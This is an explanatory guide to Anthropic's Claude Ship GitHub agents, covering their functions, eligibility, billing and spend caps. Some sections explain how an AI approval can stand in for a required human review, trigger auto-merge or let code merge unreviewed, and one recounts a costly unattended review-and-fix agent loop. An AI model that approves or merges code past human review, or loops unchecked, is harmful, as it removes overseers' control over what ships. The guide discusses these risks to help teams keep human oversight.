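# Claude Ship: who can use it, what it costs and how to set it up on GitHub

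## What Claude Ship does and the GitHub terms it relies on

Claude Ship is a set of three AI agents that work on a proposed code change after a developer submits it and before it is added to the project's main code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in beta on 23 November 2026. The agents work on GitHub, a hosting service where companies and open-source projects keep their source code and discuss changes to it. Code Review looks for bugs in the change. PR Steward fixes whatever is blocking the change. Claude Approvals applies a team's written rules about who must approve the change, and can give its own approval where those rules allow it.

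Anthropic's settings and documentation assume GitHub's vocabulary throughout. One small change is enough to introduce it.

### A pull request from opening to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop has to correct how the billing code rounds sales tax. The code is kept in a repository, which stores files and the history of every change to them. A repository can hold several parallel versions of the files, called branches. The team treats one of them, the default branch (usually named `main`), as official. The developer creates a new branch, edits the tax function there and saves the edit as a commit, a recorded set of changes with an author, a date and a short message. The developer then pushes (uploads) the commit to GitHub, which does not yet change `main`.

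Next, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the new branch's commits into `main`. *Anthropic's Claude Ship Lets AI Review and Approve Code Changes* (Park, 2026) compares this step to handing a draft to an editor before publication. GitHub gives the pull request its own page, with the diff (the lines added and removed), a comment thread and a list of automated checks. If the developer pushes another commit to the same branch, GitHub adds it to the pull request.

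Opening the pull request normally starts continuous integration (CI), a set of automated jobs that build the software and run its tests. The jobs run again after each push. Each job reports its result on the pull request page as a check, green for a pass and red for a failure. GitHub also allows a neutral result, which does not count as a failure.

Meanwhile, colleagues keep merging their own work into `main`. If one of them has rewritten the same lines of the tax function, GitHub cannot combine the two versions automatically. This is called a merge conflict, and somebody has to choose one version or write a third, then push the result.

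A colleague then reviews the pull request by reading the diff, commenting on particular lines and finishing with a general comment, an approval or a request for changes. GitHub does not let developers approve their own pull requests. If the reviewer asks for changes, the developer goes back to the branch, pushes a fix, waits for CI and asks for another review. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) gives a typical list of what follows an opened pull request: CI fails, a review arrives with six comments, and an update from `main` creates a conflict. Osmani writes that each job is tiny but pulls the developer away from other work.

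By default, failed checks and a reviewer's objections don't block a merge. Anyone with write access can merge a pull request that has failed its tests and that nobody has read, unless it has a merge conflict. Teams prevent this with branch protection, a group of GitHub settings that an administrator applies to a branch. These settings can require a certain number of approving reviews before a merge. They can also require specific checks to pass, which are called required checks.

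A team can use a CODEOWNERS file to tie approval to particular people. This text file in the repository assigns paths to owners, for instance everything in the billing folder to the payments team. GitHub requests a review from the owners when a pull request changes their files, and branch protection can make an owner's approval compulsory. In the shop's case, the merge button would stay blocked until the tests had passed and someone from payments had approved. Someone can then merge the tax fix into `main`. If the fix turns out to be wrong, the team can revert it with a new commit that undoes it.

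### Where the three agents work

Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), lists the agents in the order they act on a pull request: review, fixes, and approval decision. Each agent also works on its own, and Anthropic advises teams to add them one at a time.

Code Review reads the diff and the surrounding codebase. It comments on the lines where it finds problems and ranks each problem as Important, Nit (a minor point) or Pre-existing (a bug that predates the change). It is generally available, meaning that Anthropic has released it as a finished product.

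Several agents read the code in parallel, each looking for a different class of error. A verification step then tests their candidate findings against how the code behaves, to filter out false alarms. Depending on the repository's settings, a review starts when a pull request opens, after every push, or when someone requests one in a comment. According to Anthropic's Code Review documentation, the agents focus by default on bugs that would break the software in use. They do not look for formatting problems or missing tests, so a review without findings does not show that the tests are adequate. Code Review also adds a check to the pull request, but the check always ends as neutral, so even an Important finding does not block the merge. A team that wants findings to block merges has to set that up itself, for example with a CI job that reads the number of findings at each severity.

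PR Steward responds to failing CI checks, merge conflicts and review feedback, whether from Code Review, another tool or a person, by pushing fixes to the pull request's branch. After each push, it leaves a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. It is in public beta, so its features may still change.

In the shop's example, PR Steward could resolve the conflict in the tax function and answer the reviewer's comments while the developer was busy elsewhere. It can start on its own or wait until someone calls it. A developer can direct it by writing `@claude` and an instruction in a comment, or stop it with `@claude stop`. On its product page, *Claude Ship*, Anthropic describes PR Steward as "designed to leave approving and merging to your team" and then tells teams to use branch protection to require the approvals they want. Teams have good reason to follow that advice, because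 GitHub enforces branch protection even if the agent doesn't behave as designed.

Claude Approvals reads a policy file in the team's repository, the facts of the pull request and the approvals given so far. It posts a check showing who still has to approve and a comment explaining why. Where the policy allows it, it also posts an approving review from Claude. It is in beta too.

Anthropic likens the policy to a smarter CODEOWNERS file. CODEOWNERS matches only paths, while a policy can also depend on the number of lines changed, who opened the pull request, or a classifier. A classifier here is a model's answer to a question the team has written, such as how risky the change is. *Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for the agent, gives an example where billing code needs two people and test data needs one person once Code Review has passed. Under such a policy, the tax fix with one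 approval would show a check titled "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)". The policy's conditions cannot use CI results, so a team that wants failed tests to block a merge still has to make CI a required check in GitHub.

The launch post recommends that most customers begin in observe mode, in which Claude Approvals reports what it would decide and approves nothing.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command named `/ship` that is easy to confuse with Claude Ship. Individual developers can use the command to hand over the follow-up work on a pull request. The product page suggests it to people who cannot turn on Claude Ship for their organization because they are not administrators.

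### Approving and merging are separate acts

An approval is a recorded opinion that a change is ready to merge, and merging is the step that changes `main`. Claude Approvals produces only the opinion, as a check, a comment and sometimes a review. GitHub's own rules determine whether the pull request can merge.

This separation can leave a team with less human review than it expects. Suppose the shop's policy requires two people to approve changes to billing code, but the shop never makes the Claude Approvals check a required check. The check will show that an approval is missing, but anyone with write access can still merge. Now suppose the shop's branch protection requires one approving review and its policy lets Claude approve small changes. Anthropic points out that GitHub can count Claude's review as the required one. The rule then no longer guarantees that a second person reviews the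 change, even though nobody has changed the GitHub setting.

When a developer turns on GitHub's auto-merge option for a pull request, GitHub merges it as soon as every requirement is met. If only an approval is missing, an approving review from Claude triggers the merge.

An approval from Claude does not mean that Code Review has checked the change. A rule that lets Claude approve does not start a review by itself, so Claude can approve unreviewed code unless the policy makes approval depend on Code Review passing. Anthropic lists this among several ways a pull request can merge when only its author has looked at it. If a bot wrote the change and the policy requires no human reviewers, the change can merge without any person having looked at it. That may be acceptable for a typo fix in a help page, but it is hard to defend for the function that computes sales tax.

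### Release dates and status

Code Review is the oldest of the three. It launched on 9 March 2026, according to *Anthropic Introduces 'Code Review' to Catch Coding Mistakes Early* (Ticong, 2026). It was then a research preview, an early version that a company releases to learn from its use. It became generally available in the autumn, no later than 15 October 2026, when *Anthropic's code review push looks useful* (claudenews, 2026) commented on a report of the release in The Next Web. PR Steward and Claude Approvals arrived with the Claude Ship beta on 23 November, the date on Anthropic's own post. Some outlets, including KBY Technologies in *Claude Ship*, give the following day.

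| Date (2026) | Release | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Code Review, as a research preview | Generally available since October |
| 23 November | PR Steward | Beta |
| 23 November | Claude Approvals | Beta |

The beta is open to organizations on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic bills Code Review by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes.

Code Review changed during those months, and descriptions from the preview period still circulate. Documentation that labels it a research preview gives an average review time of 20 minutes, while the October commentary by claudenews gives six to ten minutes. Anyone planning around such a figure needs to know which version it describes.

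### Why Anthropic built it, and what it warns of

Anthropic's stated reason is that agents now write code faster than people can review it. The launch post argues that most teams want a person to approve every change, which was easy to keep up with when people wrote every line but is not when agents write much of the code, as they do on Anthropic's own Claude Code team. Anthropic made a similar case in March in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that many pull requests were being skimmed rather than read closely. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, agrees and calls the queue of waiting pull requests the new constraint on software teams.

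Anthropic's remedy has changed, though. In March it presented Code Review as "built for depth, not speed", a way to catch what hurried people miss. Its stated goal for Claude Ship is to ship code as fast as teams write it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the thinking in between. Once reviews were thorough and covered most changes, the team began looking for the least human review time that would not increase the number of reverts or incidents. This aim differs from finding more bugs, and a team that adopts all three agents should know which of the two it wants.

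The launch post also warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", and Kobie (2026) quotes those words in the headline of *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. How much the warning matters depends on the agent. If Code Review overlooks a flaw in the tax function, the colleague from payments may still spot it. If PR Steward introduces a flaw while fixing something else, a reviewer can still read its commit in the pull request. If Claude Approvals misses a flaw in a change that no person has to approve, the flaw reaches `main` once the remaining GitHub rules are met.

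The title of Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, points to a related problem. A team that already writes its code with Claude can now also have Claude review, repair and approve it. Human review works partly because the reviewer does not share the author's blind spots, but models from the same company may well share theirs. Required human approval on sensitive paths and CI tests that people have checked do not depend on Claude's judgment in the same way.

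## Checking whether an organization can use it

Whether an organization can turn on Claude Ship depends on its Claude plan, the service that hosts its code, the compliance settings on its Claude account, and the people who administer Claude and GitHub. They are best checked in that order, because the wrong plan or host makes the later checks pointless. Access can differ by agent, so an organization may be able to use Code Review but not Claude Approvals.

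### The Claude plan

Claude Ship requires a Team or Enterprise plan, according to Anthropic's product page. Both are for organizations, which pay for one seat per user and manage all users from a shared admin page. The individual plans, Free, Pro, Max and Ultra, don't qualify. An open-source maintainer with a Max subscription can't turn on the agents for a project, even as its only administrator on GitHub.

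Individuals can still get some of the same help in their own Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's Code Review documentation from August 2026 says that people on other plans can run `/code-review`, which checks a diff from the terminal without any connection to GitHub. Osmani adds that `/ship` and `/steward` run in a developer's own session too, with no need for an administrator. (The `ultra` in `/code-review ultra` names a deeper review in the cloud, not a subscription.)

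In June 2026, Anthropic listed the Enterprise plan at $20 per seat per month before tax, with an annual commitment and a minimum of 20 seats. The smallest subscription therefore cost $400 a month, or $4,800 a year, plus usage, which Anthropic billed at the per-token rates it charges software developers.

The best available figure for the Team plan is second-hand. *A practical guide to enterprise Claude Code*, by Kira on the blog of the software vendor eesel AI, lists $20 per seat per month on annual billing, or $100 for a premium seat with more usage. The guide was also last edited in June. Both prices are about half a year old, so a buyer should check them against Anthropic's pricing page.

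Any organization can buy Enterprise online without talking to a salesperson, as Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise, now available self-serve* (2026) announced in February. But Claude Ship alone is a poor reason to upgrade from Team, which already gives access to all three agents. A firm with eight developers would have to pay for twelve unused seats, about $240 a month at the June price. The main possible benefit is free credits, which Anthropic offers only to eligible Enterprise customers.

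According to Anthropic's help pages, some seats on older Enterprise plans do not include Claude Code. A developer with such a seat needs an Owner to change it before running `/ship`.

### The code host

A team passes this check if its repositories are on github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud, the version for large organizations that GitHub runs. Anthropic's Claude Approvals documentation lists both. Cornelißen (2026), on the German site KIberblick, says the same of Claude Ship as a whole.

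Support for GitHub Enterprise Server, a copy of GitHub that a company runs on its own machines, is harder to judge. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Code with GitHub Enterprise Server* lists Code Review as supported, with the same reviews as on github.com, but it predates the launch of Claude Ship and doesn't mention PR Steward. Cornelißen reports that PR Steward also runs on Enterprise Server once the company has connected its server to Claude, and he lists Anthropic's PR Steward documentation among his sources.

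The October document gives his report some indirect support. To connect a server, a company installs a GitHub App, which gives outside software specific permissions on chosen repositories. Installing it already involves granting permission to push code and to read CI results for automatic fixes, both of which PR Steward would need. So the report is plausible, but a company thinking of buying a plan for this feature should ask Anthropic first.

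Anthropic's document says that Code Review runs on Enterprise Server. Cornelißen implies that it doesn't, by naming PR Steward as the only exception to the github.com rule. Anthropic's document is the better evidence, although it is older. Neither source says that Claude Approvals works on Enterprise Server, so a company should assume that it doesn't.

Code Review runs on Anthropic's machines, so even a supported server works only if those machines can reach it to copy the code and post comments. If the server is behind a firewall, the firewall has to allow connections from the addresses Anthropic publishes. A server that accepts no outside connections can't be used. Companies that connected their server some time ago may also need to update the app's permissions. GitHub does not update an existing app when Anthropic adds a permission to the standard set, so an administrator has to add it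 by hand and an owner of each installation has to approve it.

Some GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers, many of them European, pay for data residency, which keeps their code in a region they choose. claudenews, commenting on The Next Web's October report, writes that Code Review works for these customers but that they don't qualify for the free credits. This is weak evidence, and it predates the beta of the other two agents. The Approvals documentation mentions github.com and GitHub Enterprise Cloud but doesn't cover data residency. GitHub gives data-residency customers a separate address on ghe.com, so a strict reading of "github.com" would exclude them. These customers should get a written answer from Anthropic about each agent.

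A team on GitLab cannot use Claude Ship. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic does not mention GitLab in connection with it. Anthropic documents a way to run Claude in GitLab's CI system, but the team has to build and maintain the jobs itself. GitHub is the only host mentioned in the Approvals documentation, so teams on Bitbucket or Azure DevOps can't use it either. Copying the code to GitHub wouldn't help much, because the agents work on pull requests, and the team would still be opening those on its original host.

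### Compliance settings

Organizations with strict duties over their data can have restrictions placed on their Claude account. Anthropic lists five that rule out Claude Approvals:

- Zero Data Retention (ZDR) means that Anthropic does not keep what the organization sends to Claude or what Claude sends back.
- The HIPAA configuration is for organizations that handle patient data under HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information.
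- With customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK), the customer controls the keys that encrypt its stored data and can make the data unreadable by withdrawing them.
- FERPA settings are for schools and universities, whose student records come under the US law of that name.
- Access Transparency, as cloud companies generally use the term, gives customers a log of when the provider's staff looked at their data.

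According to the documentation, Approvals is "not available" with ZDR, the HIPAA configuration or CMEK, and organizations with FERPA or Access Transparency settings "can't start" it. The second wording may allow an organization that was already running Approvals when it adopted one of those settings to keep using it. A new customer with any of the five settings can't use Approvals.

Anthropic does not give reasons for these exclusions, so they can only be inferred, and the most likely reason is data storage. Claude can answer a single question and keep nothing afterwards, but an agent that follows a pull request for days probably has to store something between pushes, such as a copy of the code or a record of its earlier findings. Zero retention would rule that out. With customer-managed keys, Anthropic would have to encrypt each new store of data with the customer's key, and with Access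 Transparency, it would have to log staff access to that store.

HIPAA and FERPA raise a related problem because developers sometimes copy real patient or student records into test files, and a failing check can print them in its log. A hospital's agreement with Anthropic would have to cover every service that might store such data. If this explanation is right, some of the exclusions could disappear as the beta matures, since they depend on engineering and contracts. Zero retention looks harder to support because the agent needs a memory.

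There is good evidence that the ZDR exclusion covers all three agents. Anthropic's August documentation already barred ZDR organizations from Code Review, and Cornelißen writes that ZDR, the HIPAA configuration and customer-managed keys each rule out Claude Ship as a whole. For the HIPAA configuration and customer-managed keys, Anthropic's own statement covers only Approvals, and the wider claim rests on his article. An organization with either setting should plan on having none of the agents unless Anthropic tells it otherwise. The FERPA and Access Transparency restrictions appear only in the Approvals documentation, so a university might be able to use Code Review, but it should ask Anthropic before promising that to its developers.

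Organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) gain no access to Claude Ship from the beta announced in *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026), which Anthropic published the day it launched Claude Ship. The safeguards detect sophisticated misuse of Claude without requiring Anthropic or a cloud provider to keep the customer's data. Anthropic developed them with more than 100 customers, and some of those, including Wells Fargo, say they keep the logs in their own systems under their own keys. Anthropic files the post under Claude Platform, its service for companies that build software on its models. The Approvals documentation, which describes the Claude Ship beta released that same day, still excludes ZDR organizations.

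### Who can switch the agents on

Setting up Code Review requires permissions in both Claude and GitHub. An Owner or Primary Owner has to enable it in the Claude organization's settings, and someone with the right to install GitHub Apps has to install Anthropic's app and choose which repositories it can access. In a small company, one person may be able to do both, but in a large one, the IT department may have bought Claude while a platform team runs GitHub, and the two will have to agree. The GitHub administrator should know that the app asks for more access than a review needs, because other Claude features use the same permissions.

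If a company has its own GitHub server, the Owner also needs permission to create an app on it. The connection only has to be set up once.

Cornelißen writes that an Owner also has to switch on PR Steward in the organization's settings. Pogorelec notes that administrators can enable it for individual repositories, as they can with Code Review. A company can therefore try both agents on one low-risk repository without exposing the rest of its code to them.

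By contrast, anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn on Claude Approvals once the prerequisites are in place, according to Anthropic. Pogorelec also says that merging the file in a connected repository is enough to start the agent, so nobody has to open the Claude settings at that point. Without branch protection, any developer with write access could turn on Approvals without the Owner knowing, and the policy they merge could let Claude approve changes.

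Several Claude features use the same GitHub App, so a repository that someone at the company connected for another feature may already meet the connection prerequisite.

An Owner can turn Approvals off for the whole organization, and it stays off even if someone merges a policy file. This is the safer choice while the company is still testing Code Review. Later, when some teams want Approvals and others don't, a GitHub administrator can use CODEOWNERS and branch protection to require named people to approve any change to the policy file. CODEOWNERS has to cover the file's path before the file exists, or someone can merge the first version without their approval.

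### Two examples

A software company with 30 employees on the Team plan and its code on github.com passes the first two checks. At the annual price that Kira gives, its 30 standard seats cost $600 a month, whether or not it uses Claude Ship. Enterprise seats had the same price in June, but on that plan the company would also pay by the token for all its ordinary use of Claude. The eligibility rules give it no reason to switch to Enterprise.

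The company has never asked Anthropic for special data terms, so it probably has none of the five compliance settings. The Owner should confirm this, because a colleague may have requested one for a contract with a large customer. The head of engineering is both an Owner in Claude and an administrator on GitHub, and can connect a repository alone. If a dozen developers can merge to `main`, any of them could start Approvals as soon as the repository is connected. It would be sensible for the head of engineering to turn Approvals off first, then enable Code Review on one repository, and return to Approvals when the team has agreed on a policy.

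The second organization is a hospital group on the Enterprise plan with the HIPAA configuration. Its developers use GitHub Enterprise Cloud to maintain an appointment system. The group meets the plan and host requirements but not the compliance requirement. Anthropic's documentation rules out Approvals, and if Cornelißen is right, Code Review and PR Steward are unavailable too. An Owner's approval does not change this. Nor does it help that the appointment code contains no patient data, because the HIPAA configuration applies to the whole organization, not to individual repositories.

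The group still has a few options. After a warning about protected health information, Anthropic's help pages refer to separate instructions for using Claude Code in "local mode" on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan. The compliance office should read those instructions before any developer opens a repository whose test files might contain real records. Local mode would at best help individual developers with their own changes, without automatically reviewing every pull request. The group could also ask Anthropic whether it may set up a second Claude organization, without the HIPAA configuration, for code that never touches patient data. The group's lawyers would also need to decide whether that is acceptable.

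The table below sets each condition against each agent. "Reported" marks an answer that comes from Cornelißen or claudenews and that Anthropic should confirm.

| Condition | Code Review | PR Steward | Claude Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or Enterprise plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plan | No | No | No |
| github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
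| GitHub Enterprise Cloud with data residency | Reported yes | Ask Anthropic | Ask Anthropic |
| GitHub Enterprise Server, connected | Yes (October 2026) | Reported yes | Assume no |
| GitLab and other hosts | No | No | No |
| Zero Data Retention | No | Reported no | No |
| HIPAA configuration | Reported no | Reported no | No |
| Customer-managed encryption keys | Reported no | Reported no | No |
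| FERPA or Access Transparency settings | Ask Anthropic | Ask Anthropic | Cannot start |
| Who can switch it on | An Owner, after a GitHub administrator installs the app | An Owner | Anyone who can merge a policy file, once the prerequisites are met |
| Who can keep it off | An Owner | An Owner | An Owner, for the whole organization |

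## How usage is billed and how to cap it

A Team or Enterprise seat includes access to Claude Ship but not the agents' work. Anthropic bills that work by the token and deducts the charge from the organization's usage credits, which are separate from the usage included in the subscription. Cornelißen reports this for Claude Ship as a whole, and Anthropic's October documentation describes the same billing for Code Review. A company therefore pays for its first review even if its developers have used little of their included usage.

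### From a GitHub event to a charge

When a developer opens a pull request, pushes a commit or writes a comment on GitHub, an agent starts if the repository is configured for it to respond to that event. The agent uses tokens to read code and write comments or fixes, and Anthropic deducts their price from the usage credits without anyone having to approve each charge.

Suppose the online shop's sales tax fix is in a repository where Code Review runs after every push and PR Steward starts on its own. When the developer opens the pull request, Code Review reports a rounding error and PR Steward pushes a correction. That push should start a second review, because the review setting covers every push to the branch. The shop therefore pays for at least three pieces of work after the developer opens one pull request: the first review, the correction and the second review.

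According to Anthropic, a review costs more when the pull request is large, the codebase is complex, or many suspected bugs need verification. The agents also read the surrounding code, so a three-line edit to a function that the whole shop depends on could cost more than a long edit to the help pages.

According to Anthropic's help pages, Team Owners can buy usage credits in advance, while Enterprise customers on seat-based plans pay at the end of each month for what they used. Usage-based Enterprise plans include no allowance, so customers pay Anthropic's standard developer rates for all usage. Credits bought in advance expire after 12 months and are nonrefundable, so a small first purchase makes sense for a Team Owner who wants to try Code Review on one repository. If the organization later moves to Enterprise, the unused balance moves with it.

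Some companies get Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform and pay for it on their cloud bill. Their Code Review charges still appear on the Anthropic bill, so a finance team that watches only the cloud account won't see them.

### What starts a charge

| Event on GitHub | Code Review | PR Steward | Claude Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pull request opens or leaves draft | Runs, unless the repository is in Manual mode | Can start, unless it is in Manual mode | Evaluates the pull request if the repository has a policy |
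| Someone pushes a commit | Runs in "After every push" mode, or if the pull request is subscribed | Can respond if the push causes a failed check | Probably evaluates again |
| A CI check fails | No charge | Works on a fix | No charge expected |
| A change to `main` causes a conflict | No charge | Works on the conflict | No charge expected |
| A reviewer leaves feedback | No charge | Works on the feedback | May update its count of approvals |
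| Someone comments `@claude review` | Runs once | No charge from the comment itself | No charge expected |
| Someone comments `@claude steward` | No charge from the comment itself | Starts | No charge expected |

Comments can start reviews that the repository's settings would not have started. `@claude review` works in every mode and on drafts, which automatic reviews skip. `@claude review always` also subscribes the pull request to a new review after each later push. The shorter command did this too before July 2026. An August version of Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* still describes the old behavior, so developers who follow it will misjudge what their comments cost.

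The Re-run button in GitHub's Checks tab, which people often press with little thought when a check looks wrong, also changed. It had no effect on Code Review in August, according to Anthropic's documentation from that month, but by October it started a new review.

Outsiders cannot run up the bill on a public repository by proposing changes. They normally work from a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account, and Code Review reviews a pull request from a fork only when someone with write access asks for it. Later pushes to the fork don't start another review. Cornelißen writes that PR Steward also does not start on pull requests that come from forks, are drafts or were opened by bots.

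PR Steward can cost money on a pull request that its author has forgotten. According to Anthropic's product page, the agent keeps pull requests up to date as the main branch changes. In a busy repository, a branch open for three weeks may conflict with `main` several times, and each conflict gives the agent more work unless it is in Manual mode.

Usage can get expensive when agents loop. A reviewing agent comments, a coding agent pushes a fix, and the push starts another review, all with nobody watching. In *I Accidentally Spent 1.5 Million Yen on Claude*, a developer who goes by gogotanaka describes losing that sum (about $10,000 at 150 yen to the dollar) to a loop between Code Review and AI agents. This is one person's account, and the coding agents may not have included PR Steward, but it involved the same combination of a reviewing agent and a coding agent that can push. He now recommends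 running reviews once per pull request instead of on every push. That setting stops each fix from triggering another review, and it is the sensible one for any repository where an agent can push.

Cornelißen reports that Claude Approvals uses tokens even in observe mode, where Claude approves nothing. The agent still has to evaluate each pull request to report what it would have decided. Anthropic lists billing among the things to check before adding a policy file.

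The classifiers in a policy almost certainly add to the bill, because each is a question that a model uses tokens to answer. A policy with six classifiers could require six answers for every pull request, and may require new ones when the code changes. Anyone who can merge a policy file can start these charges. A policy can also affect how often Code Review runs.

The `/ship` command can incur both kinds of billing. Its work in the developer's own session should count as ordinary usage. Claude then pushes the branch, opens a pull request and lets the review run. If the organization's Code Review agent does that review, it draws on usage credits as usual.

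### Setting a limit for each agent

An Owner can cap spending on Code Review under Organization settings > Usage, in the entry for the Claude Code Review service. Anthropic tells administrators to configure a monthly limit there, which suggests that no limit exists until they do. Anthropic's March announcement describes the cap as covering all reviews in the organization, so one busy repository can use up the month's budget for the others. To limit spending on a single repository, an administrator can change its trigger or turn its reviews off.

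Some people who follow these directions won't reach the organization's billing page. According to Anthropic's setup guide for Claude Tag, an agent that answers in team channels, administrators whose role doesn't let them view billing land on their personal usage settings instead, as do people on single-seat Team plans or in trial organizations without usage billing.

When spending reaches the Code Review cap or the usage-credits balance runs out, the agent skips the next review and posts one comment on the pull request. The comment gives the cause and links to the page where an administrator can fix it. According to the August documentation, reviews resume at the start of the next billing period, or immediately once someone raises the cap. A review already in progress may well finish, so the month's total could end a little above the cap.

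A skipped review does not block the merge, so teams that rely on Code Review may merge unreviewed code for the rest of the month. A CI job that counts Important findings can make this worse if it treats a missing count as zero, because a review skipped when the budget runs out will then look like a clean one. The job should fail, or at least warn, when it finds no count. Teams also should not expect Code Review to catch up later by itself. In "Once after PR creation" mode, the event that starts a review has passed, so somebody will probably have to request the missed reviews by comment.

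PR Steward has no spending limit until an administrator creates one, according to Cornelißen, who cites Anthropic's documentation for the agent. This is plausible because Anthropic's rules for Claude Tag set no upper bound on that agent's costs for an Enterprise customer who pays by invoice until someone adds one. An administrator should check the Usage page and create a separate limit for PR Steward before enabling it. If PR Steward stops at its limit the way Code Review does, it will decline new work and leave the branch as it last pushed it, so the author could return to a pull request with only some of its review comments answered.

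Cornelißen mentions no limit for Claude Approvals. If the Usage page offers one, an administrator should set it. Otherwise, administrators can control usage by limiting how many repositories have a policy and how many classifiers each policy contains.

gogotanaka also advises setting a monthly limit for the whole organization. It is a useful backstop, though a blunt one. Anthropic's help page says that people who exceed their spend limit can't use Claude, Cowork or Claude Code again until the next billing period unless the limit changes. If the agents' spending counts toward the same limit, a loop on GitHub could stop developers from working in their own sessions. The limits on individual agents should be low enough to take effect first.

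Code Review stops when a Team plan's prepaid balance runs out, so the balance caps spending as long as nothing refills it. gogotanaka, whose company was on a Team plan, noticed his loss in a feed of credit card transactions, which suggests that the card was repeatedly charged for more credits. Owners should check whether automatic top-ups are on before relying on the balance as a cap.

Code Review's analytics page shows weekly spending and a breakdown by repository, and the settings page shows the average cost of a review for each repository. These figures are estimates at list price. The repository breakdown leaves out reviews that Claude never posted, so the invoice can differ.

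### Turning off usage credits does not stop the agents

According to Cornelißen, who cites Anthropic's Claude Ship documentation, an agent that is on keeps running after an Owner turns off usage credits, and Anthropic keeps billing for it.

This is probably because the switch has another purpose. According to Anthropic's help pages, usage credits let people keep working after they reach their seat's limit. Turning credits off would then stop that extra use without affecting the agents, which never draw on the seats' allowance. This would also explain why an empty balance stops Code Review and the switch does not. The risk is greatest on a seat-based Enterprise plan, where charges are billed at the end of the month and there is no prepaid balance to run out.

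What stops the charges is turning off Claude Ship itself in the organization's settings. When only one agent is causing trouble, a narrower measure may be enough:

- An administrator can turn off Code Review for a single repository from the menu beside its name. Manual mode is weaker, because comments still start reviews and subscribed pull requests still get one after each push.
- A developer can comment `@claude stop` to halt PR Steward on one pull request. It can still work on others.
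- An Owner can turn off Claude Approvals for the whole organization.

During a loop, the Owner should turn off Claude Ship before looking for the cause. Any coding agent from outside Claude Ship will need its own off switch.

### The launch credits

Eligible Enterprise organizations can claim at least $10,000 in free credits, according to Anthropic's launch post. They must claim the credits by 15 January 2027 and use them within 30 days of claiming. Cornelißen says the credits range from $10,000 to $50,000, depending on the number of Claude Code seats, but does not say how many seats are needed for the higher amounts.

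It is less clear what the credits pay for. Anthropic calls them "Claude Ship credits", which suggests they cover all three agents, but the URL of the terms linked from the launch post still refers to free Code Review credits. Anthropic may have reused the terms from its October credit offer, made when Code Review became generally available. A company that wants to use the credits for PR Steward should check that it can, and one that claimed credits in October should also ask whether it can claim again.

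There may be further limits on who is "eligible". The October offer excluded customers with GitHub data residency, according to claudenews, and the same exclusion may apply now. Customers whose compliance settings rule out the agents would have nothing to spend the credits on.

An organization should set its spend limits before it claims the free credits. The agents keep running until somebody turns them off, so ordinary charges will probably begin when the credits run out or expire. The organization may also want to ask Anthropic whether free credits count toward a monthly limit. If they do, a $2,000 cap would leave most of a $10,000 grant unused. The repository costs on the analytics page don't account for credits, so they give some idea of what the same reviews would cost once the credits are gone.

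### Claiming after the setup

The 30 days start when the organization claims the credits, even if no agent can use them yet. To spend $10,000 in that time, the organization has to use about $333 a day, weekends included.

Suppose a company claims its credits on Monday, 7 December, and then asks its GitHub administrator to install the app. The request waits for a security review, and the first repository goes live on 21 December. The credits expire on 6 January, which leaves 16 days, mostly over the holidays when many of the company's developers are away. It would have to use $625 a day to avoid losing any credits.

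The better order follows Anthropic's setup advice to connect one repository, set a monthly limit, check the average cost per review and then add more repositories. The company could do this in December and pay for the first few reviews itself. In early January it could connect the other repositories, try PR Steward in Manual mode and put an approval policy in observe mode. If it then claimed the credits on Monday, 11 January, they would last until 10 February, and the agents would already be running on the first day.

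Waiting until the deadline, a Friday, would gain only four more days and leave no time to resolve a question about eligibility or reach an Owner who is on holiday. In December, the company should confirm that it is eligible and that an Owner will be available, leaving only the claim for January.

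## Estimating the monthly cost and judging its value

The latest known average price of a review, from March 2026, is good enough for a first estimate of how many reviews a budget or a grant of free credits will cover. After a few weeks, that estimate should be replaced with one based on the prices of real reviews.

### What Anthropic has published

When Code Review launched as a research preview, Anthropic said the average review cost $15 to $25. Its setup documentation gave the same range after a July update, when the product was still in preview.

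No newer average is known. The Taiwanese news report *Anthropic Claude Code 程式碼審查全面開放 效率提升三倍* (林, 2026), on the general release of 15 October, gives new review times but no price. Cornelißen writes that Anthropic states no fixed price per review, and he quotes no average.

The March range could now be too high or too low. Reviews have become faster since the preview, which should lower the cost of each one if the agents are reading less, but not if Anthropic is just running more agents at once. Anthropic has also added Quick, Standard and Deep review levels, without giving their prices in its launch post. A Deep review presumably costs more than a Quick one, but it isn't clear which level the old average corresponds to.

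Nir Zabari, an AI researcher whom InfoQ (2026) quoted in April, guessed that $15 to $25 pays for about three million tokens at the prices of Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models. That is $5 to $8 per million tokens. If the guess is about right, the agents read and write far more text in a review than the diff contains.

No per-task price is known for PR Steward or Claude Approvals, as neither the launch post nor Cornelißen gives one. An average for PR Steward would be of little use anyway, because fixing a one-line merge conflict and fixing a failing test suite are such different jobs.

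### A budget for 400 pull requests

The basic formula is:

**monthly review cost = pull requests × reviews per pull request × average cost per review**

A company's developers might open 400 pull requests a month and push to each one four more times before merging. With one review at opening, the company pays for 400 reviews a month. With a review at opening and after every push, it pays for five reviews per pull request, or 2,000 in total. If developers request a single review on only a quarter of the pull requests, it pays for 100.

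| When reviews run | Reviews a month | At $15 each | At $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request, for a quarter of pull requests | 100 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Once, at opening | 400 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| At opening and after every push | 2,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

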